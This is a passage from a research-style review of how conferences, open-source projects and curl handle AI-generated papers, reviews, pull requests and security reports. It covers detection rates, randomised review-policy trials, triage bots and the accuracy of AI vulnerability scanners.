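| Average reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average review length, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Area chairs' quality rating, standardised | −0.05 | 0.03 |

The differences in acceptance, average score and average confidence were no larger than chance would produce. Reviews under the limited-use rule were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher. Adjusting for length halved the difference in ratings, so the higher ratings may partly reflect length rather than quality.

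In a second comparison, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,920 reviewers who had accepted either rule to one of the two rules. Across 940 papers reviewed by both groups, the groups' scores for the same paper differed by 0.002 points on average, with a margin of error of about 0.07. Area chairs rated the two groups' reviews equally.

Many reviewers ignored their rule, which makes these near-zero effects harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues ran Pangram on 500 reviews from each of the two randomised groups. It found detectable AI text in 51.8% of reviews under the ban and 64.6% under the limited-use rule. This is direct evidence that a rule changes behaviour, but the change affected only about 13 reviews in 100. If AI-written text raised a reviewer's score by half a point, the average scores of the two groups would differ by about 0.06, which is too small for the experiment to detect.

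The survey answers imply a much larger difference in AI use between the groups, since 91.5% of respondents under the limited-use rule had used a language model, compared with 22.5% under the ban. On those figures, the experiment would have detected a change in scores of much more than a tenth of a point from using AI at all. So it is fairly good evidence that light help with reading and wording has little or no effect on scores, but it can't show what happens when reviewers delegate the whole review to AI.

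Of the 425 reviewers under the limited-use rule who answered, 36.5% also admitted at least one forbidden use. About 24% had asked a model to brainstorm feedback or questions, 16% had it draft an outline or part of the review, and 15% had it identify the paper's strengths or weaknesses. Respondents also reported uses that the rule didn't mention, such as checking technical correctness (40.7%) and expanding notes into full text (22.8%), which Pangram would normally label as AI. They blamed their workload and uncertainty about what was allowed.

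Around 76% of those who had used AI said it saved them time, and the same share said it improved their reviews, while 12.5% said reviewing took longer. These are impressions, and Kim and colleagues cite research showing that people overestimate how much AI helps them. The 1,486 respondents were also only about 7% of those eligible, and 41% of the reviewers among them had won the conference's top reviewing award, compared with 25% of all reviewers. Reweighting to correct for the awards barely changed the rates of admitted breaches, which became 23.3% and 35.9%.

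Many respondents doubted that a conference could enforce any rule on AI use, and some called the hidden-instruction test "already obsolete". A few concluded that only a total ban is defensible, because any permitted use tends to expand. Others thought unenforceable rules punish only honest people, and wanted to judge reviewers by the quality of the reviews they sign. Several proposed that conferences supply an approved AI tool that logs its use.

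### NeurIPS screens its position papers

Position papers argue for a view about the field instead of reporting new experiments. For its 2026 position-paper track, NeurIPS required authors to write the papers substantially themselves and to use AI only for copy-editing or similar changes. NeurIPS (2026) explained that a reader can't tell whether the author of a plainly AI-written paper has checked every line, so submitting one leaves the checking to reviewers. This is close to calling such papers slop, but the chairs were judging the writing, not the argument.

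The chairs ran Pangram on the submissions. By default it divides a paper into passages of 250 to 350 words and flags each one it rates more than 75% likely to contain AI text. It flagged every passage in 273 of 969 papers (28.2%). As a check, the chairs tested 159 papers from the 2022 meeting of FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing whose papers resemble position papers. Pangram flagged less than half of the text in every one of them.

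A long passage can be flagged because of a few AI-written sentences, so the chairs switched to passages of about 100 words. This lowered the share of submissions with at least 90% of their text flagged from 42.7% to 12.7%. It also made the detector miss more AI-written text. Ten position papers that the chairs had ChatGPT write all scored 100% with the default passage length, but only seven reached 90% with the shorter passages.

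The final decisions combined Pangram's scores with other evidence:

| Decision | Text flagged | Further grounds | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | At least 90% | None | 77 |
| Reject | At least 80% | An author had submitted several solo papers, or had another paper rejected at this stage | 79 |
| Reject | At least 50% | Authors denied using AI or declared nothing | 22 |
| Ask for evidence | 80% to 90% | None | 123 |

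In total, the chairs marked 178 papers (18.4%) for desk rejection, normally without appeal, and requested proof of compliance for 123 (12.7%). These thresholds were lenient. Pangram flagged at least half the text in 62.3% of submissions, or about 600 papers, so roughly 300 of them went on to reviewers. The rule also gave people a reason to be honest, because those who declared AI use could have up to 80% of a paper flagged without penalty, while those who denied it faced a lower threshold. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia had worried that people would stop declaring AI use if doing so invited suspicion, but this rule treated those who declared it more leniently.

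The chairs did too little testing on papers like the ones they were judging. They took one 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT papers and had GPT-5.5 edit or rewrite it in various ways. Pangram flagged the clearly forbidden rewrites and none of the permitted edits, but zero errors in ten trials is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 26%. The 159 older papers are better evidence, although they don't rule out an error rate of almost 2%, which would mean 18 wrongly flagged papers among 969. The older papers also date from before ChatGPT, so they don't show how often Pangram would flag papers that people wrote themselves and then had AI edit throughout. An author would be rejected unfairly only if the detector were wrong about most of the paper, which is unlikely if its errors are scattered. But heavy editing affects the whole paper, and the chairs classed heavy copy-editing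 and translation as borderline cases.

Authors who could appeal had until 15 June 2026 to supply an online version history showing the paper before any AI editing, immediately after the most substantial AI edits, and as submitted. They also had to supply an analysis showing that AI had added no new substance. The chairs argued that the research community shouldn't bear the burden of distinguishing careful AI users from careless ones. The requirement is a reasonable way to protect reviewers' time, but an honest author who had kept no drafts could not meet it. NeurIPS (2026) repeated the figures of 178 and 123 in its June newsletter but gave no results of the appeals. No later count of successful appeals appears to be public, so the rate of wrongful rejections is unknown.

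### AI that helps reviewers

Conferences have also used AI to improve or add reviews. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial on 44,831 reviews at ICLR 2025, selecting half for automated feedback. An hour after a reviewer submitted one of these, a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model, checked it for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. Two copies of the model proposed comments, a third merged them, a fourth removed inaccurate or petty ones and a fifth formatted the rest. Automated tests then blocked feedback that was unconstructive, repeated the reviewer's words or had the wrong format. Only the reviewer and the organisers could see the feedback, and the reviewer was free to ignore it.

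The system sent feedback on 18,946 reviews, at about 50 cents each. Reviewers revised 26.6% of these, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised text in 89 of 100 cases. However, Thakkar and colleagues had chosen those cases from reviews whose reviewers had adopted most of the suggestions, so the 89% doesn't apply to feedback in general. ICLR accepted 32.3% of the papers with at least one review selected for feedback, compared with 30.8% of the others, a difference that chance could explain.

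The trial improved some reviews but saved nobody any time. Selecting reviews for feedback made them 14 words longer on average and authors' replies 48 words longer. Thakkar and colleagues take this as a sign of engagement, but it also means more to read and write. The system mostly asked for more detail. It seldom pointed out misunderstandings, because to do so it had to quote the passage that proved the reviewer wrong. At least one reviewer pasted the system's suggested questions into the review word for word, so the trial may have added a little AI text to the ICLR 2025 reviews that Shen and Wang sampled.

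AAAI, a conference covering all of AI, went further and had AI write whole reviews. It had received more than 30,000 initial submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, and had nearly tripled its committee to over 28,000 people. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review. The system examined a paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate stages. It could run Python code to check mathematics and search the web for related work, and it criticised and revised its own draft. All the reviews were ready in less than a day and cost less than $1 per paper. They contained no scores or recommendations, and the conference did not replace any human reviewers.

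Authors and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses, each rating one review on several statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). AI reviews were rated better than human ones on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors (by 0.67 points) and raising points the respondent hadn't considered (0.61). They were rated worse for overemphasising minor issues (0.38), making technical errors of their own (0.22) and giving unhelpful suggestions (0.11). Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. People who responded may have had stronger opinions than those who didn't.

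About 47% of the committee members who answered agreed that the AI had found problems that a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said that it had changed their evaluation of the paper, while 55.6% said it hadn't. The pilot shows that a conference can produce a useful extra review of every paper almost for free. It had no control group without AI reviews, so it can't show whether the decisions improved. It also didn't reduce the committee's workload, because it didn't replace any human reviewers.

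In October 2026, King and Worthington reported in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that AI reviews beat those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct, even though editors and authors had judged the human reviews to be unusually good. They also cite two smaller comparisons with differing results. On 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. But when two editors of a cardiology journal rated reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which were AI-written, they preferred the AI reviews on five of seven criteria. The studies used different AI systems and human reviewers, which could explain the difference. Even if AI writes better reviews, it may not reliably decide which papers to reject. In laboratory tests, AI judges were much worse at scoring papers than at finding faults in them.

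### What researchers have observed, and what they infer

In their survey of the arms race, Wang and colleagues describe a sequence in which easily produced AI-written papers lead to AI reviewing, AI reviewing encourages authors to write for the AI reviewers, and conferences respond by introducing tests, which people learn to evade. They rate the evidence for each step separately because hardly any study has observed the whole sequence.

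The best-documented claims are that AI makes papers quicker to produce, that conferences can run AI reviewing on a large scale, and that authors can manipulate AI judges. Even for these, Wang and colleagues distinguish what has been shown to be possible from its effects. Researchers who use AI submit more papers, but the evidence is mostly observational, and machine learning was already attracting more people.

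Wang and colleagues find much less evidence for how people adapt once a conference starts to enforce a rule, and they warn against treating the announcement of a policy as proof that it works. At NeurIPS, the share of position papers with at least 90% of their text flagged by Pangram's default settings rose from 11.9% in 2025 to 42.7% in 2026, the year of the new rule. In the datasets and evaluations track, which had a different policy, the share rose from 0.8% to 9.3%. The rule didn't stop the growth, but without a comparison group nobody can say how many AI-written papers it kept away. The randomised ban at ICML does have a comparison group, and it shows a modest reduction in AI text, though only over a single round of reviewing. It isn't yet known whether the reviewers who lost their papers will stop using AI or just stop pasting its answers.

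## Repository records and surveys of code contributions

Open-source projects do most of their filtering in public. For each pull request, GitHub shows who opened it, how many lines it changes, who closed it and whether a maintainer merged it. Researchers can therefore follow hundreds of projects without anyone's cooperation. But GitHub doesn't show whether a contributor used AI or whether a change was worth reading, so researchers have to infer these things from the records or ask the people involved.

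### More pull requests, fewer merges

Afroz and colleagues chose 294 active projects with at least 5,000 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) and at least 100 contributions a year. After removing self-identified bot accounts, they had 1,224,374 pull requests from 2023 to 2025 and 822,133 issues (entries in a project's public list of bugs and requests).

AI coding tools reached every project at about the same time, so the researchers had no unaffected group to compare with and used the projects' own past instead. For each measure, they fitted a statistical model to the usual weekly level and normal variation in 2023 and 2024, then forecast 2025 on the assumption that nothing had changed. The estimated effect is the difference between the forecast and what happened. For example, the model forecast about 7,650 pull requests a week across the 294 projects, and about 520 more than that arrived.

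The table shows how much 2025 differed from the forecasts. One-time contributors are people who submitted exactly one pull request or issue to a project.

| Contributors | Pull requests | Share merged | Issues | Share of issues completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | +6.8% | −1.1% | −8.1% | −3.4% |
| Returning | +6.9% | −3.5% | −12.4% | −8.1% |
| One-time | +5.8% | −18.2% | +4.0% | −10.3% |

Chance could easily explain the 4.0% rise in one-time contributors' issues, but not the other differences.

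The largest effect is the 18.18% relative drop in one-time contributors' merge rate. The rate was nine percentage points below the forecast, which implies about 41% instead of 50%. One-time contributors send few pull requests, roughly 420 a week in the forecast, against 7,200 from returning contributors. The 294 projects therefore got about 50 more unmerged one-time pull requests a week than expected, or one per project every six weeks. Returning contributors sent nearly all of the extra volume, and maintainers merged a slightly smaller share of their work than before.

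On average, then, 2025 was nothing like the denial-of-service attack in the paper's title. Some projects had a much harder year. Kibana, a data-charting program from Elastic, went from 364 pull requests a week in 2024 to 545 in 2025. Kibana's increase equals about a third of the sample's excess, although much of it may have come from Elastic's own staff.

The 1.1% fall in the overall merge rate deserves the least weight, because the rate fell by more than that in both groups that make up the total. Afroz and colleagues made a separate forecast for each row of the table, so the rows needn't be consistent with each other. Still, the mismatch suggests that effects of one or two per cent are too small for this method to measure.

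### What a break in 2025 can establish

Afroz and colleagues chose 2025 because maintainers' complaints in 12 blog posts, 24 Reddit threads and 13 threads from a mailing list for people who mentor newcomers pointed to that year. One mentor used to enjoy correcting beginners' mistakes because they showed that someone was learning, but now felt like a free code checker for robots. Another described a contributor who opened a nonsensical AI-written issue and then an AI-written pull request to "fix" it, which deleted large blocks of working code.

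The forecasts establish that 2025 was different from 2023 and 2024. To check that the method doesn't find a break at whatever date is tested, the researchers also tested a false date, January 2024. The pull request measures showed no significant effect at that date, which makes ordinary growth a less likely explanation for the 2025 results. The issue measures did show a significant effect, so issues were evidently changing before 2025, and the two right-hand columns of the table are much weaker evidence.

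The forecasts can't establish that AI caused the difference. The researchers didn't observe who used AI, and they acknowledge that GitHub's growth or other changes in who takes part could have had similar effects. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the baseline years include some AI use, and the method would miss any effect that AI had already had by the end of 2024. A lower merge rate could mean that strangers' contributions got worse, or that maintainers had less time and patience for strangers, in which case some good contributions from newcomers weren't merged.

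The data also stop in December 2025, before the largest increases that other sources report. In *Extracting Signal from the Noise*, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, counted roughly 44 "AI classified" pull requests a month in one repository in the third quarter of 2025 and 167 in April 2026. Documentation, mostly translations, fell from 24% to 5% of these pull requests, while new features rose from 31% to 43%. New features are a bigger burden than wrong translations because somebody has to maintain the code for years.

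### Pull requests that maintainers called slop

The keyword search by Raskin and colleagues measured slop more directly. It found 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had called slop, in only 76 of the 10,000 projects. Two projects accounted for about 42% of them. Hugging Face's transformers, a library for running AI models, had 454, and click, a Python tool for building command-line programs, had 291. Half of the 76 projects had fewer than five each. Most of the 1,074 people who opened these pull requests opened just one, but one person opened 52.

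The earliest dates from July 2024. There were at most five a month until August 2025, then 50 in October and 62 in January 2026. The count reached 342 in May 2026 and stayed almost level, at 327 in June and 335 in July, when the search ended. This could mean that low-quality submissions had stopped increasing, that maintainers had tired of labelling them, or that more projects had restricted outside contributions. At least one project had its worst months afterwards. Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, reports that Apache DataFusion, a database engine, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer and 500 by mid-October. The number of people opening their first pull request there each month more than tripled between June and October.

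Of the flagged pull requests, 97.9% closed without a merge, including a few that their authors withdrew. Half of these closed within about six and a half hours. Eleven were merged and 27 were still open. The high rejection rate doesn't show that maintainers are good at recognising slop, since someone who applies the label has usually already decided to reject the change. The short closing time doesn't measure the work involved either, because it is mostly time spent waiting for a maintainer to look. Plausible changes that take days to refute may never get the label.

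Raskin and colleagues compared these pull requests with 166,884 that Gousios and colleagues had studied before AI coding tools existed. Maintainers had merged 84.73% of the older ones. But in both collections, the typical pull request had one commit (a saved set of changes) and changed two files. Half of the flagged ones added no more than 33 lines, while a few very large ones raised the average to 1,414. A size limit would catch those few but miss the typical flagged pull request.

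Only 13.9% of the pull request authors said upfront that they had used AI, and another 1.6% said so after a maintainer asked. Two thirds had linked theirs to an issue, so a rule requiring a link would have stopped at most a third of them. About 4% protested, some by denying that they had used AI. The protest rate is a poor measure of how many flags were wrong, because a beginner whose work a project calls slop may leave without protesting.

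The researchers also recorded the reasons maintainers and bots gave for flagging or closing each pull request. The table shows the most common reasons, along with build failures. More than one reason could apply to a pull request.

| Reason | Maintainers | Bots |
|---|---|---|
| None given | 439 | 0 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | 0 |
| Change made no sense | 122 | 0 |
| "Looks AI to me" | 117 | 54 |
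| Change was pointless | 92 | 0 |
| Broke other contribution rules | 88 | 79 |
| Author's profile | 82 | 12 |
| Duplicate of an open pull request | 76 | 0 |
| No evidence of testing | 67 | 10 |
| Fix didn't solve the problem | 64 | 0 |
| Program failed to build | 42 | 0 |

Raskin and colleagues write that maintainers gave no reason for most of the pull requests, but the count is 439, about a quarter, and all but 100 of those came from transformers and click. Raskin and colleagues suspect fatigue, though a project may also have a policy of not arguing with people who send slop. The reason "Looks AI to me" is a guess about origin and risks false positives. Among the reasons about the code itself, a machine can check whether a program builds or a test is missing, but judging that a change is senseless, pointless or wrong is much harder to automate. Maintainers gave those harder reasons 278 times,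 compared with 42 for build failures.

Bots did little of the flagging and closing. They flagged 1.7% of the pull requests on their own, and a bot and a maintainer both flagged another 0.4%. Bots closed 5.9%, or 10.2% if the transformers and click repositories are left out.

### What maintainers estimate

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports many open-source projects, gives a much higher figure for slop in *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time* (October 2026). It estimates that 25% of incoming pull requests are low-quality "AI slop", and 31% in large projects. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, reports that 234 people were surveyed and describes the same 25% as "low quality or AI-generated". The two descriptions differ, and a maintainer who counted every AI-assisted change would give a higher figure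 than one who counted only the low-quality ones.

Only 111 respondents answered the question behind this estimate, according to Rudra (2026) in *Red Hat Funded a Report*. The foundation recruited them through its newsletters and social media and through partners, including Red Hat, the software company that sponsored the survey. It also offered people who finished the questionnaire a discount on its training courses. People with strong feelings about AI contributions probably had more reason to take part.

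In the survey, 59% of maintainers said that contributions had grown since generative AI arrived, as did 69% of those in projects with more than 50 contributors. In these large projects, 64% of maintainers said that AI-assisted contributions had lengthened reviews, 63% worried about burnout, and 60% worried about code quality. Carter, in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*, attributes the delays partly to submissions that look clean at first but lack proper tests or don't fit the program's design.

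AI users in the same survey said it cut their reviewing time by more than 40%. Both answers can be true, because a maintainer may spend less time on each change while the queue gets longer. Contributors' answers are harder to reconcile with repository records. About six in ten said they checked AI-written code line by line and tested it fully, and only about one in five said they never mentioned using AI. Raskin and colleagues found that 84.5% of the contributors whose pull requests they examined hadn't mentioned it. The two groups hardly overlap, though, since people who read the foundation's newsletters are unlikely to be typical of people who send slop.

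### Why the figures are so far apart

The 294 projects that Afroz and colleagues studied received about 8,200 pull requests a week in 2025, so a 25% share of slop would mean roughly 2,000 slop pull requests a week. Raskin and colleagues found 335 across 10,000 projects in all of July 2026.

Their count is a lower bound because most projects never use the search terms, even if they get plenty of slop. Maintainers also delete some of the evidence, and seven flagged pull requests disappeared between the search and the analysis. The growth may partly reflect the spread of the phrase "AI slop", which Raskin and colleagues acknowledge had become a community meme.

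The survey estimate has other errors, which probably make it too high. Respondents gave impressions from memory, and an infuriating pull request is easier to remember than twenty routine ones. The estimate also averages people's answers, so a small project that gets four pull requests a month counts as much as one that gets 400 a week. In the large company-run projects that receive most pull requests, returning contributors send most of the changes, and it is unlikely that a quarter of those changes are slop. The true share of slop across all pull requests is probably well below 25% and well above the labelled share.

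Surveys and repository records also differ on how much filtering AI does. Three in four maintainers told the Linux Foundation that they use AI tools to vet contributions, usually to summarise a change or look for logic errors. Yet GitHub's records attribute 97.5% of the flagging and 90% of the closing to maintainers. If a maintainer pastes a change into a chatbot, reads that it duplicates an existing function and closes it, the records show only the maintainer's action. They can't show how often this happens, or whether the maintainer would have decided the same way without AI.

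Lamb writes that maintainers increasingly approve pull requests based on what seems to be only a coding agent's approval, and that this is making DataFusion's code worse. Some low-quality code may therefore be merged with a human's name on the approval, and neither the labels nor the merge rate would show it.

### The remedies that maintainers prefer

After interviewing 11 maintainers, Afroz and colleagues drew up 11 remedies and asked people in open source how likely they were to adopt each one. They received 229 valid answers. The right-hand column gives the share of respondents who answered "likely" or "very likely".

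| Remedy | Effort | Would adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter automatic tests and quality checks | Low | 73% |
| Close submissions with obvious warning signs unread | Low | 71% |
| Make contributors show that they understand their change | Medium | 67% |
| Require disclosure of AI use | Low | 63% |
| Require a stated plan or permission before review | Medium | 62% |
| Fit the AI policy to the project's purpose | Medium | 60% |
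| Flag risky submissions by account age, size or timing | Medium | 58% |
| Use AI reviewers as a first filter | High | 48% |
| Judge the contributor's intent before the code | High | 43% |
| Require verified identity or a member's endorsement | High | 39% |
| Rotate triage duty or share it with the community | High | 34% |

In Afroz and colleagues' survey, less than half of the respondents supported each remedy that takes high effort, while every other remedy had majority support. The researchers worry that the easiest measures fall hardest on beginners' rough first attempts. But the survey recorded intentions, and nobody tested whether any of the remedies works.

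In one survey, 48% of respondents would let AI reviewers act as a first filter, while in another, three in four already use AI to help them vet contributions. One interviewee said that "LLMs are very poor at detecting other LLMs". The surveys asked different people, but their results are consistent if maintainers are happy to take AI's advice and reluctant to let it turn contributors away.

Automatic tests, the favourite remedy, stop code that doesn't work, but Lamb complains that much AI-written code is correct and solves the wrong problem, or a problem that nobody has. The tests also use computing time. On some days in the autumn of 2026, DataFusion's tests took more than seven hours to start because the project ran them for everyone who submitted a change. It now runs them in contributors' own copies of the project, using the contributors' allowances of computing time, and the wait is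 back to minutes.

### What triage bots check

Most triage bots check details surrounding a change rather than the code itself. The ones that Raskin and colleagues found check whether the contributor has filled in the project's template, shown evidence of testing or taken over someone else's issue. A bot at the transformers project flags new accounts and accounts that have copied unusually many projects within 24 hours. Hugging Face considered blocking people by account age or past merged work, but decided that this would exclude too many.

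Django, a toolkit for building websites in Python, has published its checks on code contributions in detail. *Week ending 2026-04-12 (Week 15)* (2026) records that nessita, one of the Fellows whom Django's foundation pays to look after the project, added them in spring 2026. The forum thread *Limiting PR creation to “verified” contributors/collaborators* lists what the bot requires.

1. The bot looks in the description for a ticket number from Trac, Django's bug tracker. The agent hasn't opened a ticket, so the bot closes the pull request. Only very short changes can do without one.
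2. The newcomer opens a ticket and tries again. The ticket must be at the stage called "Accepted", which means that somebody has agreed the problem is worth solving. It isn't yet, so the bot closes this attempt too.
3. After someone has accepted the ticket, the newcomer must mark it as having a fix attached. The bot looks for this mark every five seconds for up to a minute, in case the newcomer is still adding it.
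4. The description must contain real text in place of the template's filler. The newcomer must also say whether AI helped and how, and tick the required items on a checklist.

An agent can do everything on this list by itself except get the ticket accepted. The bot requires a person to judge a short description of the problem before anybody reads a finished change, and judging the description takes less time. However, people can also use AI to write tickets, and somebody has to triage those.

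The bot has made mistakes. A newcomer filed Django's *Adjust GitHub PR description template + bot check error emoji* after the bot closed their first contribution, a corrected typo, because the template was confusing. In *PR Quality check may need to account for ready for check-in*, Schilling pointed out that the bot might not recognise tickets that had moved beyond "Accepted" because the fix was ready to merge. If so, it would have closed the pull requests closest to completion, and Django classed the fault as serious enough to hold up a release.

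Wiles (2026), in *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world*, says that the process is "working surprisingly well". Wiles, who sits on Django's Steering Council and built an early version of the bot, does not report how many pull requests it closes or how many of those come back corrected. Wiles stresses that the closing message must explain in detail, and very kindly, what went wrong and how to fix it. Such a message makes a false positive less harmful, since an honest newcomer can correct the form and resubmit within minutes.

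Django's maintainers turned off automated code reviews because, according to *(Disabled) Automated reviews in the Django repo*, these added noise that maintainers and contributors had to sort through. The bot hasn't solved the problem of volume either. *Django Fellow Report* (nessita, 2026) describes a week in October, six months after Django added the bot, that included a ticket about restricting the number of open pull requests and the first meeting of a new triage and review team.

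Joomla, a program for managing websites, uses a gentler version. LadySolveig (2026) proposed a bot that checks whether the contributor has confirmed following the AI policy and completed the template. If not, it adds a label and a comment but leaves the pull request open. A newcomer can't lose a contribution this way, but the incomplete pull request stays in the queue.

### Bots that try out the bug

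Some projects also have AI agents do part of a maintainer's technical work. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes how Astro, a toolkit for building websites, handles bug reports. Before a maintainer looks at a report, an agent tries to reproduce the bug, suggests a fix and has the person who reported it confirm that the fix works. Fred Schott, Astro's creator, says that for five years issues came in faster than the team could handle, and that the number of open issues has since fallen sharply. Astro's process makes checking compulsory, which is the approach that did best in the laboratory tests of AI judges. An invented bug should fail at the first step because there is nothing to reproduce.

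Vercel, a web hosting company, built a larger system for its AI SDK, a free toolkit for writing AI applications. By late June 2026 the project had more than 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests. Separate agents now reproduce bugs, write fixes and review them, and a person decides what to merge. Four weeks after the system started, Vercel reported that the agents wrote 25% to 35% of the pull requests it merged and closed 70% to 80% of issues. Vercel's figures don't show how many of the closed issues described real problems that remain unsolved.

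Vercel's engineers prefer fixes from their own agents to fixes from strangers because they know how those agents have performed in the past, which shortens review. In effect, they accept a stranger's bug report but discard the code that comes with it. This may well be the better choice for a company with staff and a budget for AI, but it removes one of the usual ways for a stranger to become a maintainer.

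DataFusion still accepts outsiders' code and tries to match reviewers' effort to the contributor's. One account opened 12 pull requests there in under three hours, and several others sent changes to more than 20 projects within 30 days. Lamb uses a script to label such prolific authors, and closes their pull requests much sooner if they leave comments unanswered or reply with unedited AI text. DataFusion also limits each outsider to three open pull requests.

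For the rest, Lamb insists on changes that a person can understand. One contributor had to read their own AI-written comments and put them in their own words, which cut the change from 1,526 added lines to 1,164. Another change shrank from more than 1,200 lines to 191 before the project merged it. This takes the kind of expert attention that DataFusion is short of, and on 1 December 2026 Lamb wrote that the number of open pull requests was still climbing.

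## Case histories of security bug reports

Security reports usually arrive in private, to keep attackers from exploiting a flaw before it is fixed, so outsiders can't count them the way they count public pull requests. Curl is an exception, because its security team tries to publish every report after dealing with it and Stenberg writes about the inbox almost every week. In little more than a year, the team went from a flood of false reports to a flood of mostly correct ones.

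### False reports and the end of the bounty

Curl began paying for security reports in April 2019 (Stenberg, 2026, *The end of the curl bug-bounty*). By July 2025 the programme had uncovered 81 real vulnerabilities for a little over $90,000, or about $1,100 each, and Stenberg considered it a success. But the reports had become much worse that year. In *Death by a thousand slops* he estimated that about 5% of them were genuine vulnerabilities and about 20% were AI slop. The rest were invalid but not recognisably AI-made, although he often suspected AI.

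Stenberg tried several ways to discourage careless reporters. According to Brockmeier, he added a question to the submission form about whether the reporter had used AI. People answered honestly for three or four reports and then stopped admitting it. Bans did little, and public shaming deterred some people but not enough. He also considered a fee that curl would refund for proper reports, but he thought it was hostile to people who wanted to help, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect it.

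By 1 February 2026, Stenberg estimated that the share of real flaws had fallen from about one report in six to one in 20 or 30. In his slides for the talk that Brockmeier covered, he put slop at 30–70% of submissions and noted that the exact rate is hard to assess. His weekly e-mails, *[Daniel's week]*, have firmer numbers for a short period. The issues of 13, 20 and 27 December 2025 record 27 submissions through HackerOne, of which two were real. One report was 736 lines long. The HackerOne figures may make the inbox look slightly worse than it was, because some of the good reports in those weeks came by e-mail.

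At the start of February curl stopped paying for reports and moved from HackerOne to GitHub's private reporting system. Because it made both changes together, nobody can separate their effects. On 4 February Stenberg thought that ending the bounty might not make much difference. In *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, he wrote that fewer reports were arriving but that AI slop had already reached the new inbox, despite the lack of rewards. Later that month he said the inflow had largely stopped. But Stenberg found GitHub's system unsuitable, partly because the team couldn't publish invalid reports or label slop for its statistics. On 1 March curl returned to HackerOne, still without rewards.

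### The reports improve

The slop didn't return after the move. Reports came in faster than ever, and *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) puts the share that curl confirmed as vulnerabilities at 15–16%, slightly higher than in 2024. The table shows how the reports changed.

| Period | Reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Two years to 2022 | 129 | 17 (13%) |
| First half of 2025 | About 2 a week | About 5% |
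| Three weeks in December 2025 | 27 | 2 (7%) |
| April 2026 | 1 every 20 hours | 15–16% |
| First week of August 2026 | 7 | 1 (14%) |

The April rate in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026* works out to about eight reports a week, of which one or two were vulnerabilities. In the first half of 2025, the team had confirmed about one vulnerability every ten weeks. By April 2026, reports had increased about fourfold and confirmed vulnerabilities about thirteenfold.

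Even so, about 85% of the reports did not describe a vulnerability. About 43% of reports in 2026 described what Stenberg calls "just a bug", a real mistake in the code that doesn't endanger anyone's security. About two in five were neither vulnerabilities nor bugs, and some of these repeated an earlier report or complained about behaviour that curl's documentation explains. In the week covered by *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, seven reports produced one vulnerability, and several recent ones had only shown that the documentation was unclear. When Stenberg says that slop has practically gone, he means that people no longer send him invented functions and faked crashes, though he still has to reject most of the claims.

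### What AI scanners found in curl

In Stenberg's accounts, people judge every report. Curl uses AI before that stage, to find flaws before outsiders do and to check changes before merging them. The first accurate report that appeared to involve AI came in August 2025 from Big Sleep, a Google project, when the inbox was still full of slop. In September, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent a list of more than 200 possible problems, mostly found with an AI tool called ZeroPath, and the security company AISLE soon sent lists too. According to *[Daniel's week]* for 17 October 2025, the team had worked through 809 possible issues by then and had confirmed and fixed about 15% of them. Many of the others were too minor to be worth fixing.

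In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a model, Mythos, that it considered too good at finding security flaws for general release. Some open-source maintainers were to get early access. Stenberg accepted an offer of access but never received it, so someone with access scanned curl for him and sent a report dated 6 May. It listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities" in about 178,000 lines of code. Stenberg and his colleagues spent several hours checking them and agreed that one was a vulnerability, which they rated low in severity. Three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the fifth was a bug but not a vulnerability. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, and few of these were false positives.

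Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, at least on the evidence of one program. He added that all modern AI models are good at finding flaws and that projects that don't use them leave the flaws for attackers. The scan was a hard test, since other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months. But it did not find all of curl's remaining flaws. Paganini (2026) reports in *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* that the June release, which fixed the Mythos finding, fixed 18 vulnerabilities in total, one of them 25 years old. AISLE had found six of the 18.

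A larger test came on 5 November, when Anthropic's OSS Scanner, which searches important open-source programs for flaws, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. This time each claim came with its own report and a program that triggered the problem.

| Scan | Claims | Result after people checked |
|---|---|---|
| ZeroPath and AISLE, autumn 2025 | 809 possible issues | About 15% confirmed and fixed |
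| Mythos, May 2026 | 5 "confirmed" vulnerabilities | 1 vulnerability, 1 ordinary bug, 3 false positives |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 vulnerabilities | 5 vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs, 4 errors |

Of the 45 problems the scanner reported as vulnerabilities, 41 (91%) were real, but only five (11%) were vulnerabilities. One of the four mistaken reports had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so the 11% is not strictly comparable with earlier figures. Both scans still overstated severity, like the language models that rated bug bounty reports too severely in laboratory tests.

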